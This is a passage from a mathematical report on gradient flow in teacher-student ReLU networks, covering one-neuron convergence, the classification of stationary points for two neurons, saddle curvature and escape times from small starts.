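falls along gradient flow from every such start other than $v$ itself. A quantity of this kind, which can only fall along the flow, is called a Lyapunov function. Since $V$ falls, the path cannot leave the ball, and it converges to $v$. The proof writes $dV/d\tau$ as a quadratic form in the two lengths $\|w\|$ and $\|v\|$, with coefficients that depend on the angle, and checks that the form is negative.

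The origin lies on the surface of the ball. Tian needs this restriction because the gradient is discontinuous at the origin, and the Lyapunov argument fails on any region that contains it. In terms of length and angle, the ball is the set where $r < 2\cos t$, so it contains no start at a right or obtuse angle. It also excludes the worked example above, whose starting distance from $v$ is about 1.005.

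Without knowing $v$, one cannot choose a start inside the ball on purpose. Theorem 6 gives the probability of hitting it by chance. If the start is uniform in a ball around the origin of radius at most

$$\epsilon\sqrt{\frac{2\pi}{d+1}}\;\|v\|,$$

then gradient flow converges to $v$ with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)/2$. For $d = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, this radius is about $0.025\,\|v\|$ and the guaranteed probability is 45%. Very close to the origin, the surface of Tian's ball looks like a flat hyperplane perpendicular to $v$, so nearly half of the small starts lie on the good side. The other half make an obtuse angle with $v$, and the theorem does not cover them.

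This argument gives a much weaker guarantee for large starts. If the start is uniform in a ball of radius $\gamma\|v\|$ with $\gamma > 1$, Tian's ball fills at most a fraction $\gamma^{-d}$ of it, which is less than $10^{-30}$ for $\gamma = 2$ and $d = 100$. Tian takes this as support for the common practice of starting from small random weights with a standard deviation of order $1/\sqrt d$. For a single neuron, however, the fraction is exponentially small only because of the method of proof. The angle equation shows that the student recovers the teacher with probability 1 whenever the start has a continuous distribution in two or more dimensions, and that a large start only delays recovery.

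### Other inputs and activations

The distance to $v$ also falls outside Tian's ball, for a reason that has little to do with Gaussian inputs. Let $\sigma$ be the activation function, which is the ReLU in the rest of the report, and $\sigma'$ its slope. Then

$$\frac{dV}{d\tau} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\sigma(w\cdot x)-\sigma(v\cdot x)\big)\,\big(w\cdot x - v\cdot x\big)\,\sigma'(w\cdot x)\Big].$$

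If $\sigma$ never decreases, the first two factors never have opposite signs and the slope is never negative. No input can therefore contribute to moving the student away from the teacher. Yehudai and Shamir turn this observation into a quantitative bound. They assume that, in every plane through the origin, the inputs have a density of at least $b$ within distance $a$ of the origin, and that the activation never decreases and has a slope of at least $c$ between 0 and $2a$. Then, for $\|w\| \le 2$ and an angle of at most $\pi - \delta$,

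$$\nabla L(w)\cdot(w-v) \;\ge\; \frac{a^4 b\,c^2}{8\sqrt2}\,\sin^3\!\Big(\frac\delta4\Big)\,\|w-v\|^2.$$

The proof keeps only the inputs within distance $a$ that activate both neurons. They fill a wedge whose opening angle is at least $\delta$, and the expectation over this wedge is large enough to give the bound.

If $w$ starts in the ball $\|w-v\|<1$, the squared distance then decays at least as fast as $e^{-\lambda\tau}$ with $\lambda = a^4bc^2/210$. For Gaussian inputs and the ReLU, the best choice is $a = 2$, which gives $\lambda \approx 0.0016$. The exact solution has an eventual rate of 1, so the general bound understates this rate by a factor of about 600, but it is useful because it covers a range of input distributions. As with Tian's theorem, a small random start lies in the ball with probability close to one half.

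To get past one half, Yehudai and Shamir return to the angle. For ReLU neurons and rotationally symmetric inputs with enough density near the origin, they prove that the angle never grows and the length cannot reach zero. Gradient flow then converges exponentially from every nonzero start of length at most 2 that is not exactly opposite to $v$, at a rate that depends on how close to opposite it is. A random Gaussian start with variance $1/d$ in each coordinate has length at most 2 and an angle of at most 135 degrees, except with probability exponentially small in $d$. Their proof works directly with the two-dimensional distribution of the inputs. The scaling argument from the previous section gives a shorter proof, because for such inputs the angle equation holds up to a rescaling of time.

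Some assumption on the inputs is necessary. For any initialization that draws the coordinates of $w$ independently, Yehudai and Shamir construct a distribution on just $d$ inputs, each of them plus or minus a coordinate vector. They choose the signs so that the student neuron starts inactive on each input with probability at least one half. On such an input the gradient is zero, and no other input affects the same coordinate of $w$, so that coordinate never changes. The teacher neuron is active on all $d$ inputs. With probability exponentially close to 1, at least a quarter of the coordinates never change, and the loss stays above $1/(8d)$, which is a quarter of the loss of a student that outputs zero everywhere. Replacing each input with a narrow cloud of inputs does not remove the problem.

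The activation matters too, even when the inputs are Gaussian. For a periodic activation and a teacher direction drawn at random, the gradient at any fixed $w$ varies with the teacher by an amount exponentially small in $d$, so a tiny amount of noise hides all information about the teacher for exponentially many steps. But if the slope of the activation is bounded and stays above a positive constant everywhere, gradient descent with small steps converges from every start under mild conditions on the inputs. A leaky ReLU meets this requirement because it has a small positive slope on the negative side. The ordinary ReLU has zero slope there, so its proofs need control over the angle or the starting point.

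The angle argument can fail when the inputs are not centred at the origin, even if the student still recovers the teacher. Yehudai and Shamir ran gradient descent in two dimensions with unit-variance Gaussian inputs centred at $(0,1)$ and the teacher $v = (1,0)$. From the starts $(-1,1)$, $(-1,0.5)$ and $(-1,0)$, the student reached the teacher every time, but the angle first grew. A proof for such inputs therefore cannot rely on the angle falling steadily. Wang (2026), in *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks*, proves convergence when the student also trains an output weight that starts positive. With biases and finite data, however, Sandbrink and colleagues observed poorly aligned students turning away from the teacher.

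### Discrete steps

For gradient descent with discrete steps, Yehudai and Shamir prove convergence from inside the ball $\|w-v\|<1$. With a small enough learning rate $\eta$, each step multiplies the squared distance by at most $1-\eta\lambda/2$. They also cover stochastic gradient descent with one fresh input per step, where a noisy step could move the student out of the ball. Their proof divides training into blocks of about $1/\eta$ steps and shows that, with high probability, the student stays in the ball during each block and ends it closer to $v$. These proofs require a very small learning rate. For exact gradient steps, the largest rate they allow is inversely proportional to the fourth moment of the input's length, which grows like $d^2$ for Gaussian inputs.

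They prove the high-probability theorem for gradient flow only and expect it to extend to discrete steps. For exact gradients and Gaussian inputs, the formula for a single step confirms this:

$$w_{\text{new}} = \Big(\big(1-\tfrac\eta2\big)r + \frac{\eta\sin t}{2\pi}\Big)\bar w + \frac{\eta(\pi-t)}{2\pi}\,v.$$

If $0<\eta<2$ and $w$ is neither aligned with $v$ nor opposite to it, both coefficients are positive. The new weight then points strictly between the old one and the teacher, so every step reduces the angle. The new length is between $\min(r, 2l(t))$ and $\max(r, 1)$. These bounds prevent the angle from converging to a positive value, because another step from there would reduce it by a fixed amount. Gradient descent therefore converges from the same starts as gradient flow, and the upper bound on the learning rate does not depend on the dimension.

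### What a second neuron changes

With two student and two teacher neurons, the direction of the first student weight changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\bar w_1}{d\tau} = \frac{1}{2\pi\|w_1\|}\,P\Big((\pi-\theta_{11})v_1+(\pi-\theta_{12})v_2-(\pi-\gamma_{12})w_2\Big),$$

where $P$ removes the part along $w_1$. Li and colleagues use this equation to separate the pull of the teacher from the interaction between the students. In the one-neuron problem only the first of the three terms is present, and it always turns the student towards $v_1$.

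The angle between a student neuron and a chosen teacher neuron no longer has to shrink. Suppose the teacher weights are orthogonal, both students have length 0.1, and the first points along $v_1$. The gradient term from $v_1$ cannot turn the first student, but the term from $v_2$ turns it away from $v_1$ at 2.5 radians per unit of time. The second student is too short to cancel much of this rotation.

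The lower bound on the length fails as well. The first student's length now changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\|w_1\|}{d\tau} = l(\theta_{11})+l(\theta_{12}) - \tfrac12\|w_1\| - \|w_2\|\,l(\gamma_{12}).$$

If both student weight vectors point along $v_1$ and the second is longer than about 1.32, gradient descent shrinks the first, however short it already is. A proof for two neurons therefore needs another way to keep the weights from reaching zero.

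The distance argument breaks down because the error on an input now depends on both students. Summed over the students, the rate at which the squared distance to $(v_1,v_2)$ changes is again minus an expected product, of the network's error and

$$\sum_{i\,:\,w_i\cdot x>0} (w_i-v_i)\cdot x.$$

These two factors can have opposite signs, so some inputs push the students away from the teacher weights. Tian reports that the Lyapunov method is inconclusive for several neurons. This distance also cannot fall from every starting point, because new stationary points appear. At one of them, for orthogonal teachers, both students lie on the bisector, each with length about 0.76, and the pull toward the teachers cancels the repulsion between the students.

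With just one teacher neuron and a second student neuron, gradient descent from a small random start still recovers the teacher in high enough dimension. But Xu and Du (2023) prove in *Over-Parameterization Exponentially Slows Down Gradient Descent for Learning a Single Neuron* that the loss then falls like $\tau^{-3}$ instead of exponentially.

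## Two neurons: every stationary point

The point with both students on the bisector is one of several stationary points where two students fail to recover two teacher neurons. In October 2026, Li and colleagues found every stationary point with nonzero student weights, for two teacher weights of length 1 separated by an angle $\alpha$ of at most 90 degrees. All of them are strict saddles except the teacher's own weights.

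Three perpendicular unit vectors are enough to describe these points:

$$b = \frac{v_1+v_2}{\|v_1+v_2\|}, \qquad u = \frac{v_1-v_2}{\|v_1-v_2\|}, \qquad e \perp v_1, v_2.$$

The vector $b$ points along the bisector, $u$ completes the teacher plane, and $e$ points out of that plane. In these coordinates

$$v_1 = \cos\tfrac\alpha2\, b + \sin\tfrac\alpha2\, u, \qquad v_2 = \cos\tfrac\alpha2\, b - \sin\tfrac\alpha2\, u,$$

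so the two teacher weights differ only along $u$, the splitting direction. To recover the teacher, the students have to separate along it.

### Two earlier results

In *An Analytical Formula of Population Gradient for two-layered ReLU network*, Tian looked for stationary points with both students in the teacher plane. When the students are not parallel, using the length conditions to eliminate both lengths from the first student's equation leaves

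$$\|v_1\|\,\Lambda(v_1) + \|v_2\|\,\Lambda(v_2) = 0,$$

where $\Lambda$ depends on the two student directions and on the direction of a single teacher weight. Tian's Conjecture 1 states that $\Lambda$ is positive if the teacher direction lies between the two student directions and negative if it lies outside them. If both teacher directions were between the students, or both outside, the two terms would have the same sign and could not cancel. Theorem 4 follows: if the conjecture is true, two non-parallel students cannot form a stationary point when both lie between the teacher weights, or when neither does.

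Up to rotation, $\Lambda$ is a function of two angles. Tian evaluated it on a 10,000 by 10,000 grid of angles and found no counterexample to the conjecture. This is good evidence, but $\Lambda$ vanishes wherever the teacher direction coincides with a student direction, and a grid could miss a change of sign near those points. Even a proof of the conjecture would not settle the case where one student weight lies between the teacher weights and the other lies outside them.

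Wu, Luo and Lee, in *No Spurious Local Minima in a Two Hidden Unit ReLU Network* (2018), state in their abstract that all local minimizers are global. According to Li and colleagues, the proof covers orthogonal teachers and student weights of length 1. Fixing the length changes the problem because the student weights can then only turn. For example, two students of length 1 on the bisector are stationary under the constraint because the turning forces on them vanish, but without the constraint they would shrink. For the unconstrained loss, the result therefore excludes spurious minima only among points where both student weights have length 1.

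### The complete list

Theorem 3.5 of Li and colleagues removes the constraint and does not rely on Tian's conjecture. Up to swapping the two students, a stationary point with nonzero weights has one of these forms:

- The students equal the teacher weights, $w_1=v_1$ and $w_2=v_2$, and the loss is zero.
- Both students lie on the positive side of the bisector: $w_1=s_1 b$ and $w_2=s_2 b$, with $s_1,s_2>0$ and $s_1+s_2=r_+$.
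- Both lie on the negative side: $w_1=-s_1 b$ and $w_2=-s_2 b$, with $s_1,s_2>0$ and $s_1+s_2=r_-$.
- One lies on each side: $w_1=r_+b$ and $w_2=-r_-b$.
- If $d\ge3$, the students can also be mirror images outside the teacher plane: $w_1=r(\cos\kappa\, b+\sin\kappa\, e)$ and $w_2=r(\cos\kappa\, b-\sin\kappa\, e)$.

The lengths on the bisector are

$$r_+ = \frac2\pi\Big(\big(\pi-\tfrac\alpha2\big)\cos\tfrac\alpha2+\sin\tfrac\alpha2\Big), \qquad r_- = \frac2\pi\Big(\sin\tfrac\alpha2-\tfrac\alpha2\cos\tfrac\alpha2\Big).$$

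The lengths $r_+$ and $r_-$ minimize the loss for a single neuron pointing along $b$ and along $-b$, respectively. A single neuron of length $r$ along $b$ contributes $\frac{r^2}{4}-2r\,l(\frac\alpha2)$ to the loss, which is lowest at $r=4\,l(\frac\alpha2)=r_+$. Replacing $\frac\alpha2$ with $\pi-\frac\alpha2$ gives $r_-$. Two neurons pointing in the same direction act like one neuron with their combined length, so only the sum $s_1+s_2$ matters. Two opposite neurons are never active on the same input, so neither affects the other's best length. Tian had already found the family on the positive side.

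For the mirror-image pairs, let $\theta$ be the angle between a student and a teacher weight, which is the same for all four combinations and satisfies $\cos\theta=\cos\kappa\cos\frac\alpha2$. The length $r$ and the angle $\kappa$ solve

$$r=\frac{2\sin\theta}{\sin2\kappa+2\kappa}, \qquad (\pi-\theta)\cos\tfrac\alpha2=(\pi-2\kappa)\,r\cos\kappa.$$

Exactly one $\kappa$ between 0 and 90 degrees satisfies both equations. At this angle, the repulsion pushing the students out of the teacher plane balances the teacher's pull back towards it.

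In three dimensions, $e$ has only two possible values, and switching between them just swaps the two students. In four or more dimensions, the mirror-image pairs form a continuous family, as Tian's theorem on stationary points outside the teacher's span implies.

### Why the other points are saddles

Suppose both students lie on the positive side of the bisector. Moving $w_1$ by $\varepsilon u$ and $w_2$ by $-\varepsilon u$ separates them but keeps their sum fixed, so the student network's output does not change on inputs that activate both. It changes only near the hyperplane perpendicular to $b$, where one student can be active without the other. There the student network's output was close to zero, while the teacher's output is generally well above zero, because an input far from the origin along $u$ or $-u$ activates one of the teacher neurons. The separation raises the student network's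 output on these inputs, so the loss falls.

The Hessian gives the size of this effect. The contributions from the students alone cancel, and the second derivative of the loss with respect to $\varepsilon$ is

$$-\frac{2\sin(\alpha/2)}{\pi}\Big(\frac1{s_1}+\frac1{s_2}\Big).$$

The same formula holds on the negative side. There the curvature is much stronger, because the lengths add up to only $r_-$.

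If there is one student on each side, it is enough to move the short one. Moving $w_2=-r_-b$ along $u$ gives the curvature

$$\frac12-\frac{2\sin(\alpha/2)}{\pi r_-}.$$

This is at most $-\frac12$, because the formula for $r_-$ implies $\pi r_-\le 2\sin\frac\alpha2$.

At the mirror-image pairs the students are already apart, but in a direction that does not distinguish the two teacher neurons. Moving one student along $u$ and the other along $-u$ brings each closer to a different teacher weight, with second derivative

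$$-\frac{\sin2\kappa+2\kappa}{\pi}\cdot\frac{\sin^2(\alpha/2)}{\sin^2\theta}.$$

This is negative at every angle $\alpha$ the theorem covers, so at every listed stationary point except the teacher's weights, some movement along the splitting direction lowers the loss.

### Orthogonal teachers in numbers

For $\alpha=90°$ the formulas give $r_+\approx1.511$ and $r_-\approx0.097$. At a stationary point the loss is half the teacher's mean squared output minus half the student's. The teacher's half is $\frac12+\frac1{2\pi}\approx0.659$, which is also the loss when both student weights are zero. Two parallel students with combined length $r_+$ reduce it by $r_+^2/4\approx0.571$, leaving about 0.089. The other rows of this table follow in the same way:

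| Stationary point at $\alpha=90°$ | Student weights | Loss | Curvature in a direction of descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher weights | $v_1$ and $v_2$ | 0 | none |
| Mirror-image pair ($d\ge3$) | Length 0.847, 28.9° from the bisector | 0.074 | −0.24 |
| One on each side | $1.511\,b$ and $-0.097\,b$ | 0.086 | −4.2 |
| Both on the positive side | Lengths add up to 1.511 | 0.089 | −0.60 |
| Both on the negative side | Lengths add up to 0.097 | 0.657 | −9.3 |

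The curvatures are for directions of unit length, and the last two rows assume that the students are equally long.

Two student neurons on the positive side of the bisector thus remove about 87% of the initial loss without separating the teacher neurons. Together they compute one ReLU neuron along the average teacher direction. On the input $x=b$, the teacher outputs about 1.41 and the student about 1.51. But on $x=u$ and $x=-u$, the teacher outputs about 0.71 and the student outputs zero.

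The closer the teacher weights are to each other, the harder it is to tell from the loss whether the student has separated them. With teachers 30 degrees apart, the loss at this saddle is about 0.0038, or 0.4% of the loss at zero weights. At 15 degrees it is about 0.0005. Safran and Shamir's success threshold of $10^{-3}$ works for orthonormal teachers, but at 15 degrees two identical student neurons would meet it without having recovered the teacher.

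Adding the second student neuron on the negative side lowers the loss only from 0.089 to 0.086. With $\alpha=90°$, a quarter of all inputs activate one teacher neuron but have a negative component along $b$, so a student neuron along $b$ outputs zero on them. The short neuron at $-r_-b$ fits a little of the teacher's output on these inputs.

The mirror-image pair has a lower loss than any of the points on the bisector, even though the teacher ignores the direction $e$. Once $b\cdot x$ is fixed, the teacher's output depends only on $u\cdot x$ and the student's only on $e\cdot x$, so the two are independent. Tilting the two student neurons out of the plane can then lower the loss only by bringing the student's average output closer to the teacher's at each value of $b\cdot x$. The teacher's average rises from zero without a kink. The tilt smooths the student's average in the same way, and the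 better match outweighs the variation that the tilt adds.

### The proof in three steps

For two students, the stationary-point equations read

$$F_i = 2\pi A_{ii}\,w_i + (\pi-\gamma)\,w_j, \qquad F_i = (\pi-\theta_{i1})v_1+(\pi-\theta_{i2})v_2,$$

where $w_j$ is the other student weight, $\gamma$ is the angle between the students, and $F_i$ is the teachers' combined pull on student $i$.

**Reduction to three dimensions.** The pull $F_i$ lies in the teacher plane. The parts of $w_1$ and $w_2$ outside the plane therefore satisfy

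$$2\pi A_{ii}\,w_i^\perp+(\pi-\gamma)\,w_j^\perp=0.$$

Unless the students point in opposite directions, $\pi-\gamma$ is positive, so by this equation one outside part is a multiple of the other. If they do point in opposite directions, their outside parts do too. In both cases, all four weight vectors lie in the span of the teacher plane and one perpendicular direction $e$.

**Elimination of the splitting coordinate.** Li and colleagues next show that if either student is outside the teacher plane, neither has a component along $u$. The proof relies mainly on a lemma about the pull $F$ on a student that lies to one side of the bisector. The pull always has a positive component along $b$ and points to the same side as the student, but it makes a smaller angle with the bisector than the student's projection onto the teacher plane does. For example, with orthogonal teachers, a student pointing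 along $v_1$ is 45 degrees from the bisector, while the pull on it, $\pi v_1+\frac\pi2 v_2$, is only about 18 degrees from the bisector.

Suppose now that a stationary point has a student outside the plane. The $e$-components of the equations imply that both students are outside, on opposite sides, and that

$$F_1=(\pi-\gamma)(w_2+\lambda w_1), \qquad F_2=F_1/\lambda$$

for some $\lambda>0$. The two pulls have the same direction, so by the lemma the students are either both on the same side of the bisector or both have no component along $u$. If they were on the same side, the common pull would have to lie between their projections, because it is a sum of positive multiples of them. But the lemma puts the pull closer to the bisector than either projection, which is a contradiction. Both students must therefore lie in the plane of $b$ and $e$.

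**Two planar problems.** In the plane of $b$ and $e$, the students are at angles $p$ and $q$ from the bisector, on opposite sides of it. If $p\ne q$, the equations give two different expressions for the same quantity, $\pi$ minus the average of the two students' angles to the teachers. A trigonometric inequality, which takes several pages to prove, shows that these expressions can't be equal. Hence $p=q$. The equations then reduce to

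$$(2\pi-\gamma-\sin\gamma)(\|w_1\|-\|w_2\|)=0,$$

so the lengths are equal as well. What remains is the pair of equations for $r$ and $\kappa$ given above. Substituting the first into the second leaves one equation for $\kappa$. The ratio of its two sides increases steadily from zero to infinity as $\kappa$ goes from 0 to 90 degrees, so it equals 1 exactly once.

In the teacher plane, let $\varphi_i$ be the signed angle from the bisector to student $i$, and let $G(\varphi)$ be $2\pi$ times the sum of $l$ over the student's angles to the two teachers. The turning forces on the students balance when

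$$G'(\varphi_1)=(\pi-\gamma)\|w_2\|\sin(\varphi_2-\varphi_1), \qquad G'(\varphi_2)=(\pi-\gamma)\|w_1\|\sin(\varphi_1-\varphi_2).$$

The left-hand sides come from the teachers and the right-hand sides from the other student. Between the bisector and $v_1$,

$$G'(\varphi)=2\sin\varphi\,\Big(\varphi\cot\varphi\,\sin\tfrac\alpha2-\big(\pi-\tfrac\alpha2\big)\cos\tfrac\alpha2\Big).$$

Since $\varphi\cot\varphi<1$, this is negative for every $\alpha$ up to 90 degrees. Li and colleagues extend this result to all $\varphi$ between 0 and 180 degrees, so the teachers always turn a student towards the positive bisector.

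If the students are parallel or opposite, the right-hand sides vanish. Both students must then lie on the bisector line, and the length conditions give the three families found there. Otherwise, the two right-hand sides have opposite signs, so the students are on different sides of the bisector. The repulsion between them must push each one away from the bisector, so the angle between them, measured across the positive bisector, is less than 180 degrees.

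Suppose both students lie between the teacher weights, at angles $x$ and $y$ from the bisector, so that $\gamma=x+y$. The turning equations determine the lengths. Substituting these into the length conditions leaves two linear equations for the pair $\big((\pi-\frac\alpha2)\cos\frac\alpha2,\ \sin\frac\alpha2\big)$. This pair is not zero, so the determinant must vanish:

$$(\gamma^2-\sin^2\gamma)\Big((2\pi-\gamma)\sin(x-y)-(x-y)\sin\gamma\Big)=0.$$

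For $x\neq y$ this would require

$$\frac{\sin|x-y|}{|x-y|}=\frac{\sin\gamma}{2\pi-\gamma}.$$

But $|x-y|\le\gamma$, and $\sin t/t$ decreases between 0 and 180 degrees, so the left-hand side is at least $\sin\gamma/\gamma$, which is larger than the right-hand side. Therefore $x=y$, and the equations become

$$\big(\pi-\tfrac\gamma2\big)\cot\tfrac\gamma2=\big(\pi-\tfrac\alpha2\big)\cot\tfrac\alpha2.$$

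Both sides are the same decreasing function, evaluated at $\gamma$ and at $\alpha$, so $\gamma=\alpha$. Each student then points along a teacher weight, and the turning equations give both students length 1.

If both students lie outside the teacher weights, eliminating the lengths leaves two terms that must sum to zero. Neither term is positive and at least one is negative, so there is no solution. The hardest case, which Tian's Theorem 4 left undecided, has one student between the teacher weights and the other outside. If the outer student is within $\frac\alpha2$ of the negative bisector, comparing signs again rules out a solution. Otherwise, Li and colleagues combine the equations into an equality between two functions of the angles and prove that one is always smaller than the other.

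### Wider angles, unequal lengths and zero weights

Theorem 3.5 stops at 90 degrees, but an appendix extends the same classification to obtuse teacher angles up to about 127.5 degrees. This threshold is the solution of

$$\tan\frac\alpha2=\pi-\frac\alpha2.$$

Beyond it, $G'$ changes sign close to the bisector, so the teachers turn a student that is slightly off the bisector further away, towards the nearer teacher weight. Between the bisector and each teacher weight, the turning forces now cancel in one direction, and two parallel students of the right combined length are stationary there. With teachers 150 degrees apart, this direction is about 67 degrees from the bisector and 8 degrees from the nearer teacher weight.

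These new points are strict saddles too, because separating the two parallel students lowers the loss for the same reason as on the bisector. Li and colleagues do not classify any other stationary points that may exist at these wide angles, so their theorem does not exclude spurious minima above the threshold.

The classification also assumes that both teacher weights have length 1. Any other common length only rescales the problem, but unequal lengths change it. The longer teacher weight turns a student on the bisector more strongly than the shorter one does, so parallel students are no longer stationary there. They are instead stationary in a direction closer to the longer weight, and separating them still gives negative curvature. The rest of the proof uses the reflection that swaps the two teacher weights, which is no longer a symmetry when their lengths differ. Tian's conditional theorem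 allows unequal lengths, because they only multiply the two $\Lambda$ terms by positive numbers.

The list omits points with a zero student weight because the loss has no gradient there. None of these points is a local minimum for the angles that the classification covers. If both student weights are zero, growing either one in any direction initially lowers the loss. If only $w_1$ is zero, a local minimum would require $w_2$ to be a stationary point of the loss with one student neuron and two teacher neurons. The only nonzero points of this kind are $r_+b$ and $-r_-b$. At $r_+b$, growing $w_1$ along $-b$ lowers the loss at the initial rate $r_-/2$, and at $-r_-b$, growing it along $b$ lowers the loss at the initial rate $r_+/2$.

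Li and colleagues need a much longer argument to show that gradient flow avoids zero weights from almost every starting point. Their proof of global recovery depends on this result.

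## Two neurons from a small start: collapse, then separation

From small starting weights, gradient flow usually passes close to one of these saddles on its way to the teacher. Both student weights turn towards the bisector and grow until they are near the saddle where each has half the combined length, $r_s = r_+/2$ (about 0.755 for orthogonal teachers). They then separate, one towards $v_1$ and the other towards $v_2$. Li and colleagues analysed this path for teacher angles $\alpha$ up to 90 degrees and worked out how long the separation takes. As in the one-neuron section, $\tau$ is training time.

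### Why short students turn to the bisector

The loss terms that involve only student neurons are of second order in the student lengths. When the weights are short, the linear part dominates:

$$L = C - \sum_{i=1}^{2}\|w_i\|\big(l(\theta_{i1})+l(\theta_{i2})\big) + \text{second-order terms}.$$

The linear part, which Li and colleagues call the correlation loss, is minus the expected product of the teacher's output and the student's. It contains no interaction between students, so each short student turns independently towards the direction in which its output best matches the teacher's.

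Theorem 3.1 of Li and colleagues gives this direction. Suppose that $k$ teacher weights of length 1 all make the same angle $\alpha$ with one another. If $\alpha$ is at most 90 degrees, then for any number of students, the correlation loss has exactly one minimizer among student weights of length 1, and every student in it points along the average of the teacher weights. For two teacher neurons, this average direction is the bisector, and the result holds for angles up to about 127.5 degrees, the threshold from the previous section. Above that threshold, two short students on opposite sides of the bisector can move toward different teacher weights from the start.

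For orthonormal teachers the proof is short. Let $w$ have length 1, let $y_j = w\cdot v_j$, and write $g(y)$ for $l$ as a function of the cosine $y$. With $c = 1/\sqrt k$, Li and colleagues show that there is a constant $M>0$ such that

$$g(y) \le g(c) + M(y^2-c^2) \qquad \text{for } -1\le y\le 1,$$

with equality only at $y=c$. Since $\sum_j y_j^2 \le 1 = kc^2$, adding up these inequalities gives $\sum_j g(y_j)\le k\,g(c)$. Equality requires every $y_j$ to equal $1/\sqrt k$, which is true only for the average direction.

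Leap complexity, which measures the polynomial degree at which each relevant direction of a target function first appears, offers a related explanation. The teacher's output correlates linearly with $b\cdot x$, but it does not change when $u\cdot x$ changes sign, so the splitting direction appears only at degree two. This requires the teacher weights to have equal length; if one is longer, the output also correlates linearly with $u\cdot x$.

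The difference is large at a random start in high dimension, where each student is nearly perpendicular to the teacher plane. For example, if the teachers are orthogonal and a student's direction has a component of 0.1 along $u$, the combined pull $(\pi-\theta_{i1})v_1+(\pi-\theta_{i2})v_2$ has a component of about 2.2 along the bisector and only about 0.1 along $u$.

As in the one-neuron problem, short weights turn long before they grow. A student weight of length 0.001 at a right angle to both these teacher weights turns towards their bisector at about 350 radians per unit of time.

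### Growth towards the saddle

Once both students point along the bisector, their lengths follow

$$\frac{d\|w_i\|}{d\tau} = r_s - \tfrac12\big(\|w_1\|+\|w_2\|\big), \qquad i=1,2.$$

The sum of the lengths converges to $r_+$, with an error that decays like $e^{-\tau}$. The difference between the lengths stays constant, so two short students of similar length have almost equal lengths when they get near the saddle. Even tiny weights initially grow at speed $r_s$, so training has no long plateau near the origin.

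Li and colleagues make this precise for the full gradient flow. For any distance $\rho$, if the starting weights are small enough, the pair comes within $\rho$ of the saddle by a time that depends only on $\alpha$ and $\rho$. This requires that the starting lengths are within a fixed factor of each other and that neither student points almost opposite to the bisector. If the starting weights are independent Gaussian vectors with a small enough standard deviation, the pair reaches this neighbourhood with probability at least $1-6e^{-cd}$ for some constant $c>0$.

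### Curvature at the saddle

The correlation loss alone would keep the students together. They separate because of the repulsion between them, which is negligible while they are short. The Hessian at the saddle shows which movements this repulsion amplifies. Let

$$\mu = \frac{2\sin(\alpha/2)}{\pi r_s}.$$

By the curvature formulas given earlier, both diagonal blocks of the Hessian equal

$$\tfrac12 I-\tfrac\mu2\big(I-bb^\top+uu^\top\big),$$

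and both off-diagonal blocks equal $\frac12 I$. Its eigenvectors therefore move the two students by the same amount, either in the same direction or in opposite directions. The numbers in brackets are for orthogonal teachers:

| Direction of movement | Eigenvalue, students move together | Eigenvalue, students move apart |
|---|---|---|
| Along the bisector $b$ | 1 | 0 |
| Along the splitting direction $u$ | $1-\mu$ (0.40) | $-\mu$ (−0.60) |
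| Along each of the $d-2$ directions outside the teacher plane | $1-\frac\mu2$ (0.70) | $-\frac\mu2$ (−0.30) |

Since $\mu < 1$ for the angles considered here, the loss rises when both students move together. It is flat when one student lengthens and the other shortens by the same amount. Near the saddle, a small separation between the students grows like $e^{\mu\tau}$ in the teacher plane and like $e^{\mu\tau/2}$ outside it.

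The factor of two comes from the inputs near the hyperplane $b\cdot x=0$, where separating the students lowers the loss. The teacher's output there is $\sin(\alpha/2)\,|u\cdot x|$. Moving the students by $\varepsilon n$ and $-\varepsilon n$, for a unit vector $n$ perpendicular to $b$, raises the student network's output by a total amount proportional to $\varepsilon^2(n\cdot x)^2$. The reduction in the loss is therefore proportional to

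$$\mathbb{E}\big[(n\cdot x)^2\,|u\cdot x|\big].$$

If $n$ is perpendicular to the teacher plane, the two factors are independent and the expectation is $\mathbb{E}|u\cdot x|$. If $n=u$, it is $\mathbb{E}|u\cdot x|^3$, which is exactly twice as large because $u\cdot x$ is standard normal.

### Why the escape time is logarithmic

Let $R$ be the average of the students' components along the bisector, and let $a=|(w_1-w_2)\cdot u|$ be the gap between them in the splitting direction. Near the bisector, if the students are on opposite sides of it and have almost equal lengths, Li and colleagues' equations reduce to

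$$\frac{dR}{d\tau}=r_s-R, \qquad \frac{da}{d\tau}=\mu\,\frac{r_s}{R}\,a,$$

up to small errors. With starting values $R_0$ and $a_0$, these two equations have the solution

$$a = a_0\Big(\frac{R}{R_0}\Big)^{\mu}e^{\mu\tau}.$$

The gap grows throughout, but at first it grows more slowly than the length, because $\mu<1$. The angle between the students is approximately $a/R$, so it shrinks during the early growth even though the gap widens. It starts to increase once $R$ exceeds $(1-\mu)r_s$. For orthogonal teachers, with $R_0=0.001$, $a_0=0.0001$ and both students in the teacher plane, the solution gives:

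| Time $\tau$ | $R$ | Gap $a$ | Angle between students | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 5.7° | 0.658 |
| 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.0004 | 2.4° | 0.646 |
| 0.5 | 0.298 | 0.004 | 0.8° | 0.298 |
| 1 | 0.478 | 0.007 | 0.9° | 0.166 |
| 3 | 0.718 | 0.030 | 2.4° | 0.090 |
| 5 | 0.750 | 0.102 | 7.8° | 0.087 |

Between times 3 and 5 the gap more than triples, while the loss falls by only about 0.003. A stretch like this, where the loss hardly changes although training has not finished, is called a plateau. Near the saddle the separation lowers the loss by only about $\mu a^2/4$, so a small gap barely changes the loss.

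The students leave the saddle when $a$ reaches some fixed small size. By then $R$ is close to $r_s$, and solving for the time gives

$$\tau = \frac1\mu\log\frac{R_0^{\,\mu}}{a_0} + \text{constant}.$$

Halving the starting gap while keeping the starting length fixed therefore delays the escape by $(\log 2)/\mu$, or about 1.2 units of time for orthogonal teachers. Halving both the gap and the length delays it by only about 0.5 units, because the gap grows faster while the weights are short.

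### The escape-time theorem

Theorem 4.8 of Li and colleagues proves this formula for the full gradient flow in any dimension $d\ge2$. Let $r_{\text{init}}$ be the average starting length and $a_{\text{init}}$ the starting gap along $u$. The escape time $T_\varepsilon$ is the first time at which the students' squared distances from the bisector line add up to $\varepsilon^2$. Fix $\alpha$ up to 90 degrees, a number $C>1$ and a sufficiently small $\varepsilon$. Then there are constants $c$ and $K$, which do not depend on $d$, such that

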